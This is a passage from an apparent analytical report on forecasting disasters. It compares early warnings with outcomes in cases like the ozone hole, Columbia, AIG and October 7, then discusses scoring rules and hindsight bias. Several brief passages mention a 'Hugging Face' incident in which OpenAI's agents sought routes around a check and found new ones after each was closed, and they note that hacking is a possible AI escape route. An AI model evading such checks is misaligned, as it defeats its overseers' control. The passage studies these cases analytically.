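Some of these marks are debatable, and the choice of forecast affects them even more. If the AIG row used Warren Buffett's 2002 letter, the mechanism would be marked right and the cause doubtful, because he thought the spiral might start with a downgrade unrelated to derivatives. If the September 11 row used the aviation regulator's spring 2001 briefing to airports, both the mechanism and the country would be marked right.

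The mechanism column has no "right" in it because that was the condition for including a case. Forecasters got the cause right in five of the six cases, probably because they could already see it. Factories were making CFCs, foam had been falling off the shuttle's tank since 1981, and al Qaeda had attacked Americans before. Covid-19 is the exception, perhaps because the virus that causes it was unknown when Britain wrote its plan.

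Both forecasts marked wrong on size were underestimates, and Buncefield's planners also expected too little harm. This is weak evidence that forecasters generally underestimate harm, because people tend to write case studies about disasters that were worse than expected. The two forecasts marked right on size also have special explanations. The tile study was about losing an orbiter, which either happens or doesn't, and Britain's planners deliberately used a worst case.

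### Why forecasters missed the mechanism

Of the six cases, only the ozone hole clearly shows a process that forecasters left out because it was hard to model. Chemists knew that particles might matter but had almost no measurements of how chlorine behaved on them, and getting those measurements took laboratory work and flights into the polar vortex. AIG's default model left out demands for cash, but these were easy to calculate. AIG could have asked its consultant to assume a fall in prices and work out the cash due from the terms of its own contracts, which takes only simple arithmetic.

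A more common problem was that responsibility for a risk was split between two bodies. One NASA centre managed the tank that shed the foam and another managed the tiles it hit. American intelligence agencies mostly looked for attacks abroad, while the aviation regulator guarded domestic airports against bombs. One part of AIG stopped adding to its real estate risk while another bought more. At OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with a security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board that an internal team had noticed in May.

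Britain's pandemic planners and the people who taught airline crews to cooperate with hijackers both planned for the most likely version of the danger. They had made no obvious mistake about probabilities, since influenza was the most likely pandemic and most hijackers did want to bargain. The problem was that they prepared for almost nothing else. More accurate probabilities might not have helped, because the same versions would still have ranked first.

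In the September 11 and Hugging Face cases, the harm came from agents that chose their own way round the defences. Al Qaeda studied airport security before it attacked. OpenAI's agents were trying to get round a check that their test did not include, and when OpenAI closed one route, agents found another within days. In such cases, past routes are a poor guide to the next one, because closing a route gives the agent a reason to look elsewhere.

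September 11 fits three of these explanations, so they are not alternatives. It also matters whether anyone had described the true mechanism in advance:

- **September 11 and AIG.** Somebody had, in writing. Buffett described only the demands for collateral, however, and no known warning covered AIG's securities lending.
- **Covid-19 and Hugging Face.** People had described parts of it. Britain's 2011 strategy mentioned infection without symptoms and fine airborne particles, though it was discussing influenza. Nick Bostrom had listed hacking as something an AI might use to escape.
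- **Columbia.** Engineers considered a foam strike on the carbon panels while the shuttle was in orbit, after the damage had happened.
- **The ozone hole.** Nobody had.

A lack of imagination therefore explains the ozone hole well but the other cases less well. In most of those, someone had at least part of the right idea, but nobody with the power to act on it thought it likely enough or considered it their job.

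### What partial foresight bought

Partial foresight helped most with the ozone layer, because governments acted on the cause shared by the expected and actual mechanisms. Keeping the foam on the shuttle's tank would also have addressed a shared cause.

Governments can act on a cause without knowing the mechanism, but only if they have control over the cause. They can order factories to stop making a gas, but they can't control which virus infects people next. In the Covid-19 case, the best substitute was capacity that works against many diseases, such as laboratories, isolation beds and vaccine platforms.

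Measures designed for one mechanism did worst. Britain's antiviral drugs were useless against the coronavirus, and some measures in other cases made things worse. Training crews to cooperate with hijackers made the planes easier to take over. The International Monetary Fund, worried that investors would abandon the dollar, encouraged the financial innovation that was producing bad mortgage securities. A precaution based on the wrong mechanism can add to the harm if it requires people to cooperate with the real threat or do more of what causes it.

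### Warnings that came to nothing

All six cases are in this report because a catastrophe happened. Suppose forecasters warn of twenty disasters, give each a 10% chance, and are right about the odds. On average, two will happen. Anyone who later studies disasters will find two impressive warnings and may never hear of the other eighteen. The six cases therefore can't show how often broad warnings come true, or what people give up by acting on the ones that don't.

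The best-known collections of early warnings have the same limitation. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* covers when the first credible scientific warning came and what the authorities then did. This is a good way to study delay, but Hansen and Tickner note in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that most cases in the agency's reports are false negatives, in which warnings existed and nobody took preventive action.

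Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) studied the opposite error in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They collected 88 cases in which somebody had alleged that regulators overreacted, and accepted only four as real false alarms, according to Cambridge Network. These figures don't give the rate of false alarms among all warnings, because a case counted only if regulators had acted and the researchers judged that there was high confidence that the risk was low. This excluded warnings that everybody ignored and that came to nothing.

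One of the four was the American vaccination programme against swine influenza in 1976. That January, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died. The virus resembled the one believed to have caused the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested it had infected up to 500 recruits, and few people under 50 had any immunity to it.

Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, write that public health officials already expected a pandemic by 1978 or 1979, because new types of influenza seemed to appear about once a decade. On February 13 the virologist Edwin Kilbourne pointed out in the New York Times that the last three pandemics had come exactly eleven years apart, and urged planning for "an imminent natural disaster". Another theory held that old types of the virus returned in turn, which made a swine-type virus a plausible candidate. The forecasters had predicted the danger,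 the mechanism and an approximate date, and a virus that fitted their forecast had now appeared.

David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), met his advisers on March 10. Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely. Neustadt and Fineberg report in their chapter *Sencer Decides* that most of the others seem to have privately put the chance between 2 and 20%, but nobody argued for a number at the meeting. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone, but he got no answer.

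A flu injection takes about two weeks to give immunity, but influenza makes people ill within a few days of infection, and air travel could spread it across the country. CDC staff concluded that if they stockpiled the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak, they would start vaccinating too late. Sencer recommended vaccinating the whole population, and President Gerald Ford agreed.

The pandemic did not come. By December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and nobody had found the virus spreading beyond Fort Dix. But doctors had reported what looked like more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among the people vaccinated. The government stopped the programme on December 16, and the next health secretary dismissed Sencer.

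The absence of a pandemic is consistent with the estimates of advisers who gave it a 2 to 20% chance, but it counts more heavily against Kilbourne's confidence. The argument for acting was also incomplete. Another adviser, Reuel Stallones, reasoned that of the four possible combinations of pandemic and programme, only a pandemic without a programme would do avoidable harm to the public's health. Guillain-Barré syndrome showed that a programme without a pandemic could also do harm. By the advisers' own estimates, a programme without a pandemic was the most likely result of going ahead.

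Neustadt and Fineberg argue in *Reflections*, another chapter of their book, that Sencer should have separated the decision to produce the vaccine from the decision to inject it. Production was urgent because manufacturers had only a couple of weeks to secure the eggs in which they grew the vaccine, but injection could have waited for a second outbreak of an agreed size. Officials from sceptical states later claimed they could have vaccinated people within two months of the virus's return. Two months might have been too slow, as the CDC's staff feared.

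Sencer and Millar (2006), defending their own programme in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, still support the decision, writing that "it is better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction" when lives are at stake. Kilbourne also stood by immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Making the vaccine seems easy to justify given what anyone knew in March 1976. Vaccinating everybody without a second outbreak is harder to justify, because it exposed healthy people to whatever risks the vaccine carried. Among the six cases, early action looks like a small burden mostly because the danger arrived.

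### A mechanism without a danger: October 7, 2023

On October 7, 2023, gunmen led by Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel had obtained a plan for such an attack more than a year earlier. Israeli officers had a description of the mechanism but did not believe in the danger, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

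The plan, which Israel code-named "Jericho Wall", was about 40 pages long. The New York Times described it in an article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser republished as *Israel knew Hamas' attack plan more than a year ago*. Under the plan, Hamas would open with rockets, use drones to disable the cameras and automated guns along the border, break through at 60 points, and attack towns and military bases. The plan gave no date for the attack, but Hamas followed it closely.

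Israeli officers doubted that Hamas wanted a war and that it could carry out such a plan. In July 2023 an intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise matched the document, and called it "a plan designed to start a war". A colonel in the division guarding the border praised her analysis but called the scenario "totally imaginative". According to ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, most senior officers who discussed the plan saw it as a guide to the forces Hamas hoped to build. In the regional command's most extreme scenario, several dozen attackers would cross at six to eight points.

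The Israeli military's inquiry into the October 7 attack blamed a mistaken belief that Hamas would rather govern Gaza than fight a major war, according to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). A later committee of military experts found that the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence, Israel National News reported. The American research institute IDA contrasts this with September 11, when, in its view, American agencies failed to piece together the intelligence they had. It says Israeli analysts did piece theirs together, but their leaders would not accept the result.

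That contrast is slightly overstated, because Israel had also failed to connect some of its information. Ynet reports that intelligence officers had found an early version of the plan in 2018, but that some senior officers who read the 2022 version did not know this. The chief of staff said he had never heard of the plan before the attack. If commanders had known that Hamas had been working on it for years, they might have asked for more troops on the border.

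More troops would have been a general measure, useful against a small raid as well as an invasion. Officials privately told the New York Times that large reinforcements could have blunted or even prevented the attack. But somebody had to believe an attack was likely enough to justify moving them, and 40 pages of detail had not persuaded the officers in charge.

One remedy is to appoint people to challenge the accepted view. Shortly before the attack, the Israeli military set up "red teams" to question its assumptions about Hamas. At the end of September 2023, the teams largely agreed that Hamas did not want to escalate. One disappointing exercise does not discredit the method, but people assigned to question an assumption need a reason to reach a different answer.

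The full explanation of the October 7 failures may change. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the retired general reviewing the military's handling of the plan said he was still "beginning to understand" what had gone wrong. Three years after the attack, Israel still had no independent account of the failures, according to The Jerusalem Post's *As Israel delays a state inquiry into October 7*.

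### How knowing the outcome distorts the comparison

In 2022 the Jericho Wall document was one of several Hamas plans that Israel had collected over the years, and armies write many plans they never use. Today it looks like an unmistakable warning, which may reflect *hindsight bias*, the tendency of people who know that an event happened to see it as more predictable than it was.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in 1975, in a study reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He gave Israeli students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account had four possible outcomes. One group did not learn what had happened. Four other groups each read that a different outcome had occurred, so three of the four read a false one. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome based on the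 account.

English-speaking students who had not been told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. Telling students that the Gurkhas had won raised the average estimate for that outcome from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across different events and groups, and in every one, people who were told an outcome rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

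The outcome students were told also affected which facts they thought mattered. Students in a Hebrew-speaking class rated the relevance of a statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those told of a British victory gave it an average of 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those told that the Gurkhas had won.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average, only slightly better than before. In a third, students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome would answer, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. An investigator who honestly tries to ignore what happened may therefore still fail.

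The exact figures deserve some caution. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* records one successful attempt to repeat the study and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome. One of the failures, by Seda and colleagues in 2025, suggested that Fischhoff's original experiment does not replicate well. Subtracting 10.8 points from every judgement made in hindsight would be a mistake, but there is still a risk of overrating what people could have known.

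Documents written before the event give some protection against hindsight. Buffett's letter, the tile study and the briefing to American airports survive in their original words, so nobody has to reconstruct what their writers thought. But someone who knows how a disaster happened also knows which documents to look for, and a large enough archive will contain an early description of almost any mechanism. People did describe the mechanism in advance for September 11 and AIG, but that is little evidence that their descriptions stood out at the time.

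People's memories of their own forecasts are less reliable. In a related study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. People later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Ajeya Cotra listed her mistakes about the Hugging Face break-in after learning the facts, so she may have been more wrong than she remembered.

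The same problem affects the swine influenza programme, with the outcome reversed. Alexander's question about stockpiling looks wise now because no pandemic came. If one had come, the same evidence from Fort Dix might have made Kilbourne seem farsighted and Alexander obstructive. The advisers' range of 2 to 20% comes from interviews that Neustadt and Fineberg held after the programme had failed, when everybody knew the virus had disappeared. That knowledge may have lowered the figures the advisers remembered, and nobody can check because they did not state them in March 1976.

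## How to score a forecast that got the danger right and the mechanism wrong

If the swine influenza advisers had written down their probabilities in March 1976, anybody could have compared them with what happened to see who had done best. Statisticians do this with *scoring rules*. Under one of these, the logarithmic score, a forecaster gets one mark for the danger and another for the mechanism, and the two add up to the mark for both together. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to decide in advance what counts as a different mechanism and how much credit a near miss deserves.

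### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number, and some obvious rules reward forecasters for announcing probabilities they don't believe. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 30% chance of a flood this year. Her penalty is the gap between the number she announces and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a flood and 0 for no flood. If she announces 0.3, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If she announces 0, it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30, so she can expect a lower penalty for calling a flood impossible than for saying what she believes.

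A rule is *proper* if forecasters can expect no better score than the one they get by announcing what they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other announcement has a worse expected score. Two strictly proper rules are especially common:

- The **logarithmic score** is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.
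- The **Brier score**, which dates from 1950, takes the gap for every possible outcome, squares it and adds up the squares. Lower is better.

With the logarithmic score, Anna expects a score of −0.61 if she announces the 30% she believes, −0.69 if she announces 50% and −0.76 if she announces 10%, so she does best by being honest.

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, not on how the forecaster spread the rest. According to *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024), Bernardo proved in 1979 that every proper rule with this feature is equivalent to the logarithmic score. Selten objected in 1998 that the score has no lower limit. Anyone who gave zero probability to what happened scores minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. This penalty is harsh but has some use for catastrophes, because a forecaster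 who divides all the probability among five mechanisms has given zero probability to a sixth.

### Separate marks for danger and mechanism

Forecasters first need a *partition*, a list of possibilities of which exactly one must happen. The simplest partition for this purpose has three entries: the danger doesn't arrive, it arrives by a mechanism the forecaster named, or it arrives by some other mechanism. The last entry is the residual category.

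The probability that the danger arrives by a given mechanism is the probability of the danger multiplied by the probability of that mechanism if the danger arrives. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so:

ln P(danger and mechanism) = ln P(danger) + ln P(mechanism given danger)

For the same reason, forecasters get the same total score whether they predict two events one after the other or both at once, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes.

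Suppose the danger arrives by a mechanism nobody listed. Three forecasters had given these probabilities:

| Forecaster | Danger | Unlisted mechanism, given danger | Score on danger | Score on mechanism | Score on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.30 | 0.05 | −1.20 | −3.00 | −4.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | −1.20 | −0.92 | −2.12 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.40 | −3.00 | −0.92 | −3.91 |

Forecasters A and B took the danger seriously, while C thought it unlikely. If we score only the danger, A and B tie, far ahead of C. C overtakes A when we score the danger and mechanism together, because A was so sure of the listed mechanisms that A gave what happened a probability of only 1.5% (0.30 × 0.05), compared with C's 2%.

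The sceptic could beat A, who gave the danger six times the probability, because the two scores measure different things. A town deciding whether to buy general measures would have done better to listen to A. But if it could afford only one mechanism-specific measure, it would have protected against the wrong thing by relying on A's confidence.

The Brier score doesn't split into danger and mechanism parts this way. Over the same three possibilities, A gets 1.54, B 1.30 and C 1.86, so A stays ahead of C. But scoring the two parts separately and adding the results gives A about 2.8 and C about 2.5, which puts C ahead. The rankings differ because the Brier score squares the error on each outcome, and that error depends on the danger and mechanism probabilities multiplied together. Raising the probability of an unlisted mechanism from 0.05 to 0.40 improves the Brier score by 0.24 for someone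 who gave the danger 30%, but by only 0.04 for someone who gave it 5%. The logarithmic score improves by 2.08 in both cases, so its mechanism part doesn't depend on the probability the forecaster gave the danger.

*Calibration in Context* (2026) splits an average Brier score, or another proper score, into miscalibration (events given a 30% chance don't happen 30% of the time), discrimination (how well the forecasts tell likely cases from unlikely ones) and the uncertainty of the events themselves. This split isn't designed to score the danger and the mechanism separately. It also requires many forecasts, and a catastrophe usually provides only one.

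The example also shows why forecasters must agree on the partition, and on which parts they will score, before the event. Otherwise A's friends will want to score the danger alone, C's friends will want to score both parts, and both will have their arithmetic right. The wording of the list matters just as much. The family by the river expected river water and got sewer water. They foresaw the mechanism if their list has an entry for "rainwater from outside the house", but not if it has one for "the river". A sensible rule is to separate two mechanisms only if they call for different precautions. Forecasters also need to agree beforehand on who decides which entry an event belongs to.

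### Does this reward vagueness?

Suppose a fourth forecaster, D, also gives the danger 30% but names no mechanism and puts 100% on "other". When the danger arrives by an unlisted mechanism, D loses nothing on the mechanism, because ln 1 is zero. D's total is −1.20, well ahead of B, who tried to say how the harm might come.

This is a serious objection if forecasters may write their own lists, since an empty list can never be wrong. If everyone uses the same list, D risks a score of minus infinity, which D receives if a listed mechanism causes the disaster. A vague forecaster who gives the listed mechanisms 5% avoids that score but still does badly over time. If 40% of such disasters come by unlisted mechanisms, that forecaster averages −1.82 on the mechanism, compared with −0.67 for someone who gives unlisted mechanisms 40% every time. With only one disaster, D can still get the best score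 by luck.

One remedy is to compare each forecaster with a base rate. Meteorologists call a forecast that uses only an event's long-run frequency the *climatological forecast*, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). If the base rate for unlisted mechanisms is 40%, this forecast scores −0.92 on the mechanism in this example. Subtracting that score leaves A with −2.08, B and C with zero, and D with +0.92, which is the most anyone can gain by betting on "other". A forecaster who gives 50% to a specific mechanism with a 2% base rate gains 3.22 if she is right. The comparison still rewards vagueness, but much less than it rewards real knowledge of the mechanism.

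The other remedy is to divide the residual category in advance. The World Health Organization's "Disease X" is a single entry, but planners could split it by whether the disease spreads mainly through the air, by touch, through insects or through blood. They can do this without imagining any particular virus. With four entries, a forecaster with no views on the mechanism has to spread the probability evenly, so D scores ln 0.25, or −1.39, on the mechanism, and −2.59 in total. If B had put 70% of the residual probability on the right entry, B would score −2.48, higher than D. No division covers everything, so an "other" category always remains, but it holds less probability.

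Dividing the "other" category seems better than relying on base rates when forecasters can find a useful way to divide it. Base rates for unlisted mechanisms depend on how earlier forecasters wrote their lists, and short lists make "other" look common.

### Credit for a near miss

The scores so far count every wrong entry as equally wrong, which is unreasonable when the entries have a natural order, as sizes and dates do. Suppose forecasters divide the possible deaths in an epidemic into four ranges: under 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and over 100,000. The epidemic kills 200,000 people. Two forecasters each gave the correct range 20%, but the first put the remaining 80% on the range just below it and the second put it on the lowest range. Both get the same logarithmic score, −1.61, and the same Brier score, 1.28.

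The *ranked probability score* distinguishes between the two forecasters. At each boundary between ranges, it takes the probability the forecaster gave to a toll below that boundary, squares the difference from the true value, and adds up the results. Here the toll was above all three boundaries, so the true value is zero at each. The first forecaster's probabilities were 0, 0 and 0.8, so the penalty is 0.64. The second forecaster's were 0.8 at every boundary, so the penalty is 1.92. This would be a fair way to score Britain's figure of 200 deaths for a new disease other than influenza, if officials had attached probabilities to it.

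Places are harder to score because they don't lie in a single order, a problem weather forecasters have worked on for years. Suppose a forecaster looking at ten districts in a row predicts rain only in district 5, and it falls only in district 6. Scored district by district, the forecast has two errors, a false alarm in district 5 and a miss in district 6. A forecast of no rain anywhere would have only one error. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) traces this *double penalty* to a 2008 paper by Ebert.

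Forecasts with the wrong mechanism have the same problem. The family by the river made two mistakes, because they predicted water at the back door, where none came, and didn't predict the water in the drain. A neighbour who never expected a flood made only the second mistake, even though the family understood the house much better.

Meteorologists get round this by comparing neighbourhoods instead of single points. The *fractions skill score*, which Roberts and Lean introduced in 2008, takes the fraction of each neighbourhood where the forecast has rain and the fraction where rain fell. *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is:

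score = 1 − Σ(forecast fraction − actual fraction)² / Σ(forecast fraction² + actual fraction²)

A perfect forecast scores 1. If a neighbourhood in the row of ten districts is a district and the one on either side, the forecast fraction is one-third in districts 4, 5 and 6, and the actual fraction is one-third in districts 5, 6 and 7. The two fractions differ only in districts 4 and 7, so the numerator is 2/9, the denominator is 6/9, and the score is 0.67. The dry forecast scores 0, and so does a forecast of rain in district 2. With neighbourhoods of a single district, the near miss would also have scored 0.

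Neighbourhood scoring is only a partial fix. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect* (2026) finds that the fractions skill score still favours forecasts that spread the rain too evenly, so it too rewards vagueness. The width of the neighbourhood also matters a great deal. If it covers the whole row, rain in district 2 counts the same as rain in district 6, and the score measures only whether it rained somewhere. Scoring the danger alone likewise treats all mechanisms as one neighbourhood. Forecasters should therefore choose the width before the event too.

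### Does closeness to the truth belong in accuracy?

Philosophers disagree about whether a proper scoring rule can give due credit for being nearly right. In *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, Oddie argues that it cannot. His example is a forecast of whether the next day will be hot and whether it will rain. The day turns out hot and rainy. One forecaster was certain it would be hot and dry, which is half right. Another also ruled out a hot and rainy day, but gave a one-third probability to each of the other three outcomes, including the one that is wrong about both heat and rain.

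Oddie relies on a principle he calls *Proximity*, according to which forecasters can't become less accurate by moving all their probability to the possibility closest to the truth among those they had left open. The first forecaster should therefore be at least as accurate as the second. But a Brier score that weights every statement about the weather equally, including "hot" and "hot or dry", gives the first forecaster an inaccuracy of 0.53 and the second only 0.35.

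Oddie proves that the conflict affects not just the Brier score but every proper score that adds up weighted errors and has an upper limit on each. Any such score must penalize 50% confidence in a falsehood less than half as much as certainty in it. The Brier score penalizes it a quarter as much. Two half-sized mistakes then carry a smaller total penalty than one full-sized mistake, so a forecaster who divides her probability between two equally close wrong answers scores better than one who settles on either. Under Proximity, settling on one should not worsen her score. The logarithmic score has no upper limit on errors, but it doesn't help here because it gives the same infinite penalty to everyone who was certain of a falsehood, however close that falsehood was to the truth.

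Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, replies that Proximity is too strong a requirement. Suppose there are three planets. One person is certain there are four, and another thinks two and four equally likely. Their guesses are equally close, but Schoenfield sees nothing wrong with a score that rewards the second person for hedging. She proposes a weaker requirement, that the closer forecast should score better when everything else is equal. Adding up Brier scores for statements of the form "there are at most *m* planets" meets this requirement and gives the ranked probability score.

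"Everything else" covers a lot, as Schoenfield admits. Suppose the possible answers run from one to five planets and the true answer is three. Someone who splits evenly between one and two gets a penalty of 1.25, while someone who splits evenly between one and five gets 1.00, although five is further from three than two is. The second person's errors lie on both sides of the truth and partly offset each other. Some improper scores avoid this result, but they have the same problem as in Anna's case. A person who gives 90% to eight planets and 10% to one would expect a better score if she moved the 10% to seven, even though she has ruled out seven.

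Schoenfield proved her results only for certain ways of measuring distance. McCutcheon, in *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, found a strictly proper score that gives credit for closeness under any measure of distance, as long as the number of possibilities is finite. The method is to merge two possibilities into one, take the logarithmic score, repeat this for every pair, and add up the results, giving more weight to pairs that are close together. A forecaster who favoured a possibility close to the truth then scores well whenever those two are merged.

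The same idea works for danger and mechanism, because a sum of proper scores is also proper. Adding the score on the danger alone to the score on both parts gives A −5.40, B −3.32 and C −6.91, so A is again ahead of C, the sceptic. A beats C whenever the danger counts for at least 1.2 times as much as the mechanism. People who think the original result is unfair to A can choose such weights, provided they do so before the event.

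A related dispute is over whether the logarithmic score is a good measure of accuracy at all. Fallis and Lewis favour it over the Brier score because of cases like the following. Three hypotheses have probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the first is true. An experiment rules out the third, which raises the other two to 1/3 and 2/3. The Brier score gets slightly worse, from 0.875 to 0.889, even though the forecaster has learned something true and now gives more probability to the right answer.

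Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, describes someone who gives three true statements probabilities of 0.20, 0.81 and 0.81. When he learns that the first is true, his probabilities for the other two drop to about 0.03 because of how he thinks the statements are related. His probability that all three are true rises from 0.003 to 0.016, so his logarithmic score for the combination improves, but he is now nearly certain that two true statements are false. Dunn calls this a bad trade. Applying the logarithmic score to each statement separately and adding the results gives a total that falls from −2.04 to about −7, consistent with Dunn's judgment. This is a reason to score a disaster forecast's cause, mechanism, place and size separately, as well as the complete story.

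None of this settles which mechanisms are close to each other. In *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, Mărginean (2026) defends a single Brier-type measure against Oddie, but doubts that any one formula captures closeness. Suppose the people in a house have 90 legs in total, two each. A guess of 91 is nearer than a guess of 94, but 94 seems better because the total can't be odd. Schoenfield adds that closeness can depend on what the forecast is for. A host with fifteen chairs wants to know whether more than fifteen people will come, but a host planning a game in pairs cares more whether the number is even.

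People usually forecast disasters to choose precautions, so it makes sense to call two mechanisms close if the same precautions work against both. The two ways chlorine destroys ozone are chemically quite different, but they are very close by this standard because cutting CFCs reduces both.

### Scoring the shuttle study

The tile study is one of the few early warnings in the six cases with numbers to score. Its estimate of 1 in 1,000 per flight for tile failure, a tenth of the total, implies a total risk of about 1 in 100. After the 33 flights in its data, 79 returned safely and the 80th was Columbia's last. If the risk stayed constant, the score on the danger alone is:

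79 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.01 = −5.40

A forecaster who said 1 in 200 would have scored −5.69, and one who said 1 in 50 would have scored −5.51. One accident can't separate estimates this close, but it can expose a very bad one. The National Research Council's *Limiting Future Collision Risk to Spacecraft* (2011) quotes Richard Feynman, a physicist who investigated the Challenger accident, as saying that the estimates he heard at NASA ranged from roughly 1 in 100 from working engineers to 1 in 100,000 from management. Over 113 flights with two losses, the engineers' figure scores −10.3 and the managers' −23.0. The best score any constant estimate could have received is −10.1. The New York Times (2005) reported that NASA's own rough estimate that year was about 1 in 100, more than twice as high as the one it had issued before Columbia was lost.

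When scored on mechanism, the study oddly does much better if judges decide it was wrong than if they decide it was right. It attributed 10% of the risk to tiles, leaving 90% for everything else. Foam broke a carbon panel, so if the judges count the accident under everything else, the study scores ln 0.90, or −0.11, close to the perfect score of 0. If they instead count Columbia as the kind of accident the study described, debris damaging the heat shield, it scores ln 0.10, or −2.30.

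The 90% illustrates the problem of vagueness, because it was the share of the risk that lay outside the study, not a forecast about carbon panels. Comparing the study with a base rate removes the false credit for foreseeing the panel failure, since any reference forecast that also left 90% for other causes would score the same. Dividing the 90% among specific causes would be better still, but nobody can do that now because the study gave no probability for a broken panel. Its score on the danger is sound, but it can't be meaningfully scored on the mechanism that destroyed Columbia.

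The early steps of the study's model are easier to check than its conclusion. *NASA report warned debris could damage tiles* (Indiana Daily Student, February 2003) reported that Paul Fischbeck, one of the two researchers, had studied debris strikes on the first 50 launches and found about 25 tiles per flight with damage at least an inch across. Damage that frequent provides enough data to test a forecast within a year or two. Forecasters of rare disasters could state probabilities for such common early steps and learn whether that part of their mechanism is right long before anyone is hurt. The later steps, such as heat burning through the shuttle's skin, would remain untested.

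### Warnings without numbers

Most of the other warnings included no probabilities. The Hart-Rudman Commission called an attack on American soil "likely" within 25 years. If that meant 55%, the score is −0.60, and if it meant 90%, the score is −0.11. Raghuram Rajan wrote of a greater but still small probability of a financial meltdown, which could mean 1% or 10%, and the scores for those two differ by 2.30. Warren Buffett didn't indicate how likely the spiral of collateral calls was. Anyone who assigns probabilities to these warnings today risks hindsight bias.

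Such warnings can only be graded part by part, as in the table of the six cases. It helps if the person interpreting a forecast doesn't know which disaster it will be compared with. A part marked "not stated" should count as neither a success nor a failure. For example, a forecast that leaves out the date adds nothing to the base rate on timing, but it hasn't misled anyone either.

Adding up the marks for each part of a forecast would be a mistake, because the parts depend on each other. The aviation regulator's analysts got the country wrong because they had the hijackers' motive wrong, so counting two errors would penalize them twice for one wrong belief. The logarithmic score avoids this by using the probability of each part given the parts before it, but a warning in words rarely contains enough information to work out those probabilities.

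Part-by-part grades are still enough to compare people who disagreed about the same question at the same time. For example, readers can tell whether Buffett or Alan Greenspan was closer to the truth about derivatives without a probability from either.

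## How much probability to leave for mechanisms nobody has listed

Forecasters need to leave some probability for mechanisms nobody has listed, but it is hard to say how much. People who estimate it by intuition tend to leave too little and to give too much to any mechanism that comes with a good story.

### A flood with a story attached

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 245 students in British Columbia. In April 1982, half of them estimated the chance that a massive flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. The other half estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people. The average estimate was 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for a flood caused by a California earthquake. California is in North America, so the second figure should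 have been lower.

Professionals made the same mistake. That July, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland at an average of 0.47%, more than three times as high.

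Different people answered the two versions, so nobody in these experiments contradicted themselves. But people also contradict themselves when they see both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second question.

Their explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened. A break in relations seems quite likely if Russia has invaded Poland, and that impression raises the estimate for the whole story. Adding a step to a threat model makes it less probable, but can make it feel more probable if the step explains the next one.

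Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities, partly because scenarios favour outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps. Outcomes that could come about in many ways, each unlikely, are hard to tell as a story, and much of a residual category consists of such outcomes.

### The car that would not start

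A *fault tree* is a diagram that begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and two colleagues used one to test whether people notice causes that the diagram leaves out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) retells the experiment.

The diagram showed why a car might fail to start. It had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the whole diagram, while others saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. The researchers then repeated the test with car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. The table gives the average answers in per cent:

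| Cause | Students, full diagram | Students, branches cut | Mechanics, full diagram | Mechanics, branches cut |
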